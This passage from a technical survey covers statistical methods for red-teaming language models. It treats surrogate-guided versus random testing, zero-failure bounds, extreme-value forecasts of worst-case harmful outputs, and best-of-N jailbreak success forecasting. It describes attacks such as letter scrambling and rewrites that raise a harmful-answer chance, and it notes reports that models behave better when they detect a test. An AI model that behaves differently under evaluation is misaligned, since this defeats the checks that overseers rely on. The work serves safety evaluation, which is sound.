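Most of the increase in failures found came from using a surrogate. Choosing its tests carefully added two to five percentage points, and the tests that take little compute added nine to twelve. Careful selection had a larger effect on the variance. The paper reports a variance 15 times smaller than that of random sampling, but its baseline sampled segments with random, unequal weights. Uniform random sampling of the same number of segments would have a relative variance of about 0.044, a roughly fivefold reduction by that comparison.

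### Surrogate search against random testing

In these studies, the researchers who designed a method also ran the comparison. An annual competition for falsification tools provides a broader test, and an organizer checks the violations that participants report. Each tool gets ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes results for the Bayesian optimization entry, ConBO-LS, and the 2026 report repeats them unchanged.

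Random testing and ConBO-LS both found violations of 14 of the requirements for a car transmission, a line of five cars and a magnet controlled by a neural network. Random testing needed fewer simulations on average for 12 of the 14. But ConBO-LS starts each search by sampling 100 points without using its surrogate, and for eight of the requirements it needed fewer than 100 simulations on average. The results for those eight mostly compare random testing with ConBO-LS's initial sampling. The table shows the other six, with averages over successful attempts only.

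| Requirement | Random: successes, average simulations | ConBO-LS: successes, average simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 3 of 10, 932 | 6 of 10, 1,008 |
| Speed limit for 4 seconds at low engine speed | 10 of 10, 74 | 10 of 10, 187 |
| Speed limit for 8 seconds at low engine speed | 10 of 10, 251 | 9 of 10, 545 |
| Speed limit for 20 seconds at low engine speed | 10 of 10, 185 | 10 of 10, 249 |
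| Magnet settles near its target | 10 of 10, 39 | 10 of 10, 367 |
| All five cars keep their distance | 7 of 10, 338 | 10 of 10, 232 |

ConBO-LS, which uses a Gaussian process surrogate, succeeded more often than random testing on the two requirements that random testing sometimes failed to violate, but was slower on the four that random testing always violated. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ConBO-LS, which shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, while random testing had 1,500 for each. Still, these results give no reason to expect a Gaussian process to beat random testing when failures are common.

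Silvetti and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2017. Their method samples the next test in proportion to the surrogate's predicted probability of failure. For one transmission requirement, it needed 8.5 simulations on average, compared with 43 for the best method in an established toolbox. For an easier requirement, it needed 4.4, compared with 5.2 for uniform random testing.

FReaK, a tool that uses another kind of surrogate, did far better in the 2025 competition. It learns how the system's state changes over time, then calculates which inputs should violate the requirement. For one transmission requirement, it found a violation in all ten attempts, after about five simulations on average, while random testing and ConBO-LS never found one. FReaK learns from the whole course of each simulation, whereas an ordinary Gaussian process search uses one score per test.

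### From simulators to language models

The number of inputs is the biggest obstacle to using these methods on text. The F-16 and runway problems have two or three inputs, while a text embedding has hundreds. If Part-X halved each of 20 variables once, it would create about a million parts and, at 20 tests per part, need about 20 million tests. The grid that Moss and colleagues use to estimate the failure probability becomes impractical for the same reason.

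Sinha and colleagues avoid the grid by computing predictions only for the segments in a finite pool, and a red team could do the same with prompts. It could also imitate their quick tests by running most prompts a few times and only the dangerous-looking ones many times. In the driving study, the 5 simulations in the quick test were a subset of the 32 in the full test, so the two scores were bound to be closely related. If a red team instead used a smaller language model for its quick tests, that model might fail on different prompts than the model being tested. The 25th-percentile score would also need to change, because it doesn't reflect a near-crash that occurs in only 1 of a segment's 32 simulations, and a red team may care about a prompt that produces a dangerous answer just as rarely.

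Part-X assumes that each input always produces the same result, and Pedrielli and colleagues leave random systems to future work. Moss and colleagues have a version for random systems, which weights the observed outcomes instead of relying on the surrogate's predictions. They tried it on a simulated decision-maker with one input variable and a failure probability of about 0.04 percent. About 9 percent of the method's tests produced failures, and its estimate was more stable than ordinary random sampling's.

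Driving logs and flight records can supply an operational model for vehicles, and a developer could use logs of ordinary conversations in the same way. But an attacker chooses prompts that work, however rare they are in ordinary use, so a low failure probability in ordinary use does not limit the harm from the worst prompt.

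## Forecasting the worst case from random samples

Random tests find fewer failures than guided ones, but they let a team draw conclusions about prompts it did not test, because the team knows how likely each prompt was to be sampled.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a team draws n prompts independently from a population in which a share p of prompts fail. The chance that none of the n fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

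p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer. The table, from Kaur, shows how often a test would find no failures at several true failure rates.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% |
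| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The bound limits how many prompts fail, but not how badly. If the scores have no noise and the highest of the 520 is 0.3, the team can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.57 percent of the population has a severity above 0.3. Those prompts could have severities anywhere from just above 0.3 to the highest score the judge can give.

The formula also assumes independent prompts, but test sets often contain many variations on one template. Kaur's rough correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2 percent.

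### Why guided tests do not fit the formula

The formula multiplies 1 − p by itself once per test, so it is valid only if every test has the same chance p of failing, whatever the earlier tests showed. But EI chooses each input based on the earlier results. Suppose 1 percent of a pool fails, and all the failing prompts are in a region where the surrogate wrongly predicts low severity. A random sample of 520 prompts would contain no failures only 0.5 percent of the time. An EI search of the same size that avoids the region would never find one, so in every campaign the formula would give a limit of 0.57 percent, which is below the true rate.

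The share of guided tests that fail is not a failure rate for random inputs, even when that share is stable. *CART* (2026) describes an adaptive red-teaming system whose cumulative failure rate averaged 57.73 percent after 225 cases and 57.83 percent after 285. The paper takes this flattening as a sign that the estimate has stabilized, but the figure still measures failures only among the inputs the search chose.

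The Waymo driving study gives an input less weight the more likely it was to be chosen. Such weights can also correct for other kinds of uneven selection. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives them for inputs chosen one at a time, and *Active Testing* (2021) applies them to model evaluation. Weighted estimates had an average error of about zero across 1,000 simulated trials in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), while unweighted ones were biased.

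This correction requires every untested input to have some chance of selection, but EI always picks the input with the highest value. Mixing in random choices makes the correction possible but doesn't make the guided tests useful for estimating a rate. Suppose a search of a 10,000-prompt pool follows EI nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random. EI's preferred input has a selection chance of about 0.9, and every other input has a chance of 0.00001. Relative to uniform sampling, the guided result gets a weight of about 0.0001 and a random one gets a weight of 10, so the weighted estimate is almost the same as the average of the random tests alone.

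### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

A test with no failures still contains information about how close each prompt came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues use this information to forecast the worst query in a much larger deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). (This Jones is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the Jones of the 1998 paper on expected improvement.) The method has five steps.

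1. Draw m evaluation queries at random from the same distribution as the deployment queries.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the harmful behaviour. With a yes-or-no judge, p is the query's severity.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 scores, that share is about 1 in 1,000.
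5. Fit a straight line to the ten points, extend it to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back to a probability.

In an invented example, the probability p of a harmful output is 10⁻⁴ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻³ for the worst in 1,000. Along the line through these points, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor, here 3/4, so the base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −3, then to −2.25 for 10,000 queries and −1.69 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore a 2 percent chance of a harmful output, 20 times the highest probability in the evaluation.

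The straight line comes from extreme value theory, in which the highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. If the line slopes the usual way, extending it far enough always brings p close to 1. The method therefore needs a deployment size, and it forecasts the worst of that many random queries rather than the true worst case over every possible input.

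Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per topic, and the researchers computed the probability that the tested model would answer each with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation results instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The errors in the table are average differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual probabilities.

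| | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| With 100 evaluation queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| With 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

A log error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The line is clearly the better method and makes fewer optimistic errors, but its forecasts are still rough. Extra queries improve the line's forecasts much more than those of the log-normal fit, whose shape depends mainly on ordinary queries.

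The method did much better in a smaller experiment that counted any output containing a key piece of dangerous information. Its average log error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3.

These results are for models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now several generations old. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments by splitting one collection of generated queries into evaluation and deployment sets, so both sets came from the same source. The experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

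A small query budget is another obstacle. In the main experiment, the researchers could calculate each probability from the model's token probabilities. A red team that sees only outputs has to run each query many times to estimate its probability. Even then, a query with a harm probability of 0.001 produces no harmful output in 500 runs about 61 percent of the time. Running 100 queries 500 times each would take 50,000 runs.

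*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 20. The method samples from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then reweights the results to match the original model. It requires access to the model's weights, which an outside red team usually lacks.

### Rare kinds of input

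The forecast can fail badly when deployment includes a kind of query that the evaluation sample lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built a test in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32 percent of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A random sample of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87 percent of the time, while a deployment of 891 contains at least one about 94 percent of the time. When the sample contains none, the fitted line describes only the weaker prompts, and its forecast is too low.

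The same error occurred with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

The forecasts can also be too high. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to push the forecast up, which may be why only 34 percent of the original forecasts were too low. Forecasts also tend to be too high when scores approach a ceiling, because the line keeps rising after the scores level off. In a separate analysis of five scores, including reply length and toxicity, Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. A team therefore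 can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In the password test, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A developer could fine-tune the model this way, but a red team has to test the model it is given. No forecast from common prompts alone can work if their scores contain little information about the scores on rare prompts, for the same reason that the earlier hidden spike was undetectable.

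Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but their test avoids most of this problem. They generated 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful questions and randomly assigned 30 percent of the rewrites to the evaluation set, so almost every question had rewrites in both sets. Holding out whole questions would be a harder test of whether the forecasts stay accurate for new kinds of requests.

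### Success under repeated attempts

An attacker can also repeat a request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that forecasts the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts.

A simple forecast uses each request's observed success rate. If a request fails in all of its first 100 attempts, that rate is zero, so the forecast assumes it will never succeed. SABER instead assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. It fits the distribution's two parameters, α and β, to the number of successes for each request. Some requests with no successes so far can then still have a small positive probability. If A(n) is the observed share of requests broken within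 n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) (n/N)^α

Suppose 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Increasing the attempts tenfold multiplies the share that still fail by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. That share falls from 40 to 16 percent, so the forecast success rate within 1,000 attempts is 84 percent.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. When forecasting the results of 1,000 attempts per request from 100, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. The beta distribution passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. SABER's forecasts were too low, and therefore optimistic, in 9 of the 12. Its largest error was only about 6 points.

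The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks strongest. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly scrambling the letters of a request worked less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues caution that a fit applies only to the chosen requests, attack, model and judge. SABER also treats every success equally, so it can forecast how many requests an attack will succeed on but not how severe the worst answer will be.

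### A whole campaign as one trial

Although a guided campaign counts as only one trial, as noted earlier, it can still be evidence of safety if it finds no failure. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, the research lab of a security company, shows how to measure its value. Let q₁ be the chance that the whole campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptable model. A campaign with no failures multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

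(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

| Detection rate, unsafe model (q₁) | Detection rate, acceptable model (q₀) | Odds multiplied by | Chance the model is unsafe, from an initial 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 50% |

In the first row, one campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 random prompts used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. In the last row, the campaign provides no evidence despite its high detection rate, because it reports failures in both kinds of model equally often. The formula follows from elementary probability and doesn't depend on data from Kaur's employer, but the rates are illustrative rather than measured.

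To measure q₁, a team needs a known-bad control model. It could fine-tune a copy of the tested model to give harmful answers to a narrow class of prompts, then run the full search on the copy several times, with new random starting tests each time. If ten out of ten campaigns find the planted failure, the 95 percent lower limit on the detection rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74 percent. If only three do, the best estimate is 30 percent, and a campaign that finds nothing in the real target multiplies the odds by 0.7 at best. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models of this kind but almost never report the detection rate.

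Ten control campaigns of 300 queries each take 3,000 queries, but these don't come out of the real target's budget. A bigger difficulty is planting a failure that is as hard to find as a real one. If the planted failure covers a large, smooth region of the embedding, EI will find it easily, and the measured rate will be too high for failures that depend on an odd spelling or format. The rate can also be too high if the real target behaves better when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

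Repeating a clean campaign on the target adds evidence only if the repeats are independent. New random starts help, but repeats that use the same embedding, kernel and judge have the same blind spots. If the first search misses a failure because of the embedding, the second probably will too.

### Splitting the budget

A team that wants both a failure rate and a severe example can choose some tests at random and the rest with expected improvement (EI). It fixes the number of random tests in advance and draws them from the population its claim covers. It reports the failure rate, or an upper limit on it, from the random tests alone, and separately reports the worst input found, with a score from fresh runs.

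The US tax authority already works this way. It estimates total unpaid tax from a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It also audits returns that look suspicious, but leaves those results out of the estimate.

Henderson and colleagues also simulated combining the two programmes. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment gave substantially biased estimates of the average. Adding a little random selection greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it. A method that gave every return a known chance of selection was unbiased, but its estimates varied more.

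A red team can also use the random tests as the initial tests that the surrogate needs anyway, so reserving them adds fewer tests than it seems. The team could hold some back until the end and compare their scores with the surrogate's predictions. Unlike cross-validation on the guided tests, this checks the surrogate in regions that the search avoided.

The table shows how a budget of 300 queries could be split, assuming noise-free scores.

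| Random tests | Guided tests | Upper limit on the failure rate if no random test fails | Chance that random tests miss a region with 1% of inputs | Chance that random tests miss a region with 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 5.8% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 200 | 3.0% | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 150 | 150 | 2.0% | 22.1% | 86.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 74.1% |

With 100 random tests, the team gets a useful limit on common failures but misses the smaller region 90.5 percent of the time. Even if all 300 tests were random, the team would miss it about three times in four. To have an even chance of finding it, the other 200 tests would have to land there about 3.5 times as often as random tests do. This is possible, since the plain surrogate search by Lee and colleagues found failures at 2 to 13 times the random rate. But their figures cover all kinds of failures and come from a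 budget of 20,000 queries, and a small isolated region would be harder to find.

Guiding the choice of tests can help a lot on a small budget if the team starts with useful information. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. They weighted each failure by its potential impact, so a mistake in an irreversible action counted five times as much as one in a simple lookup. With 50 trials, their adaptive method reached 86 percent of the highest possible weighted total, compared with 25 percent for uniform testing. With 700 trials, the figures were 99.7 and 81 percent.

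Their method uses Thompson sampling instead of EI and counts every repeated failure on the same task, so the 86 percent is not the share of distinct failures found. The results support using most of a small test budget for guided search when the main goal is to find failures. But a few extra random tests lower the upper limit on the failure rate most when the budget is small. If the safety claim is about how often the model fails, the team should reserve more tests for random sampling.

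### Random prompts and determined attackers

The obvious objection to random tests is that attackers choose prompts that work. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the user queries. A clean result on ordinary queries therefore puts no limit on the failure rate for attacks, and vice versa.

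A team can partly answer the objection by drawing its random tests from a population of attacks, as Jones and colleagues did with queries written by a language model. The zero-failure bound then applies to an attacker who draws from the same population, but it offers little reassurance against a persistent one. If the true failure rate is at the 0.57 percent limit, an attacker who sends 520 random prompts from that population has a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

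Attackers can also search for the most effective wording of a question, which a random test of typical wordings doesn't measure. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful questions without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer. The most effective of 25 rewrites raised that estimate to 28 percent. A random sample of questions in their original wording would miss this weakness, but an attacker would probably find it by trying all 25 rewrites a few times each.

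Guided tests are closer to what such an attacker does, so the objection is a good reason to use part of the budget for them. However, Jones and colleagues note that optimization can find failures too rare to occur in practice. Random samples of real attacks would help show which failures attackers actually reach. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks. A developer could sample from its own logs, but attackers may change their prompts once a defence blocks the old ones.
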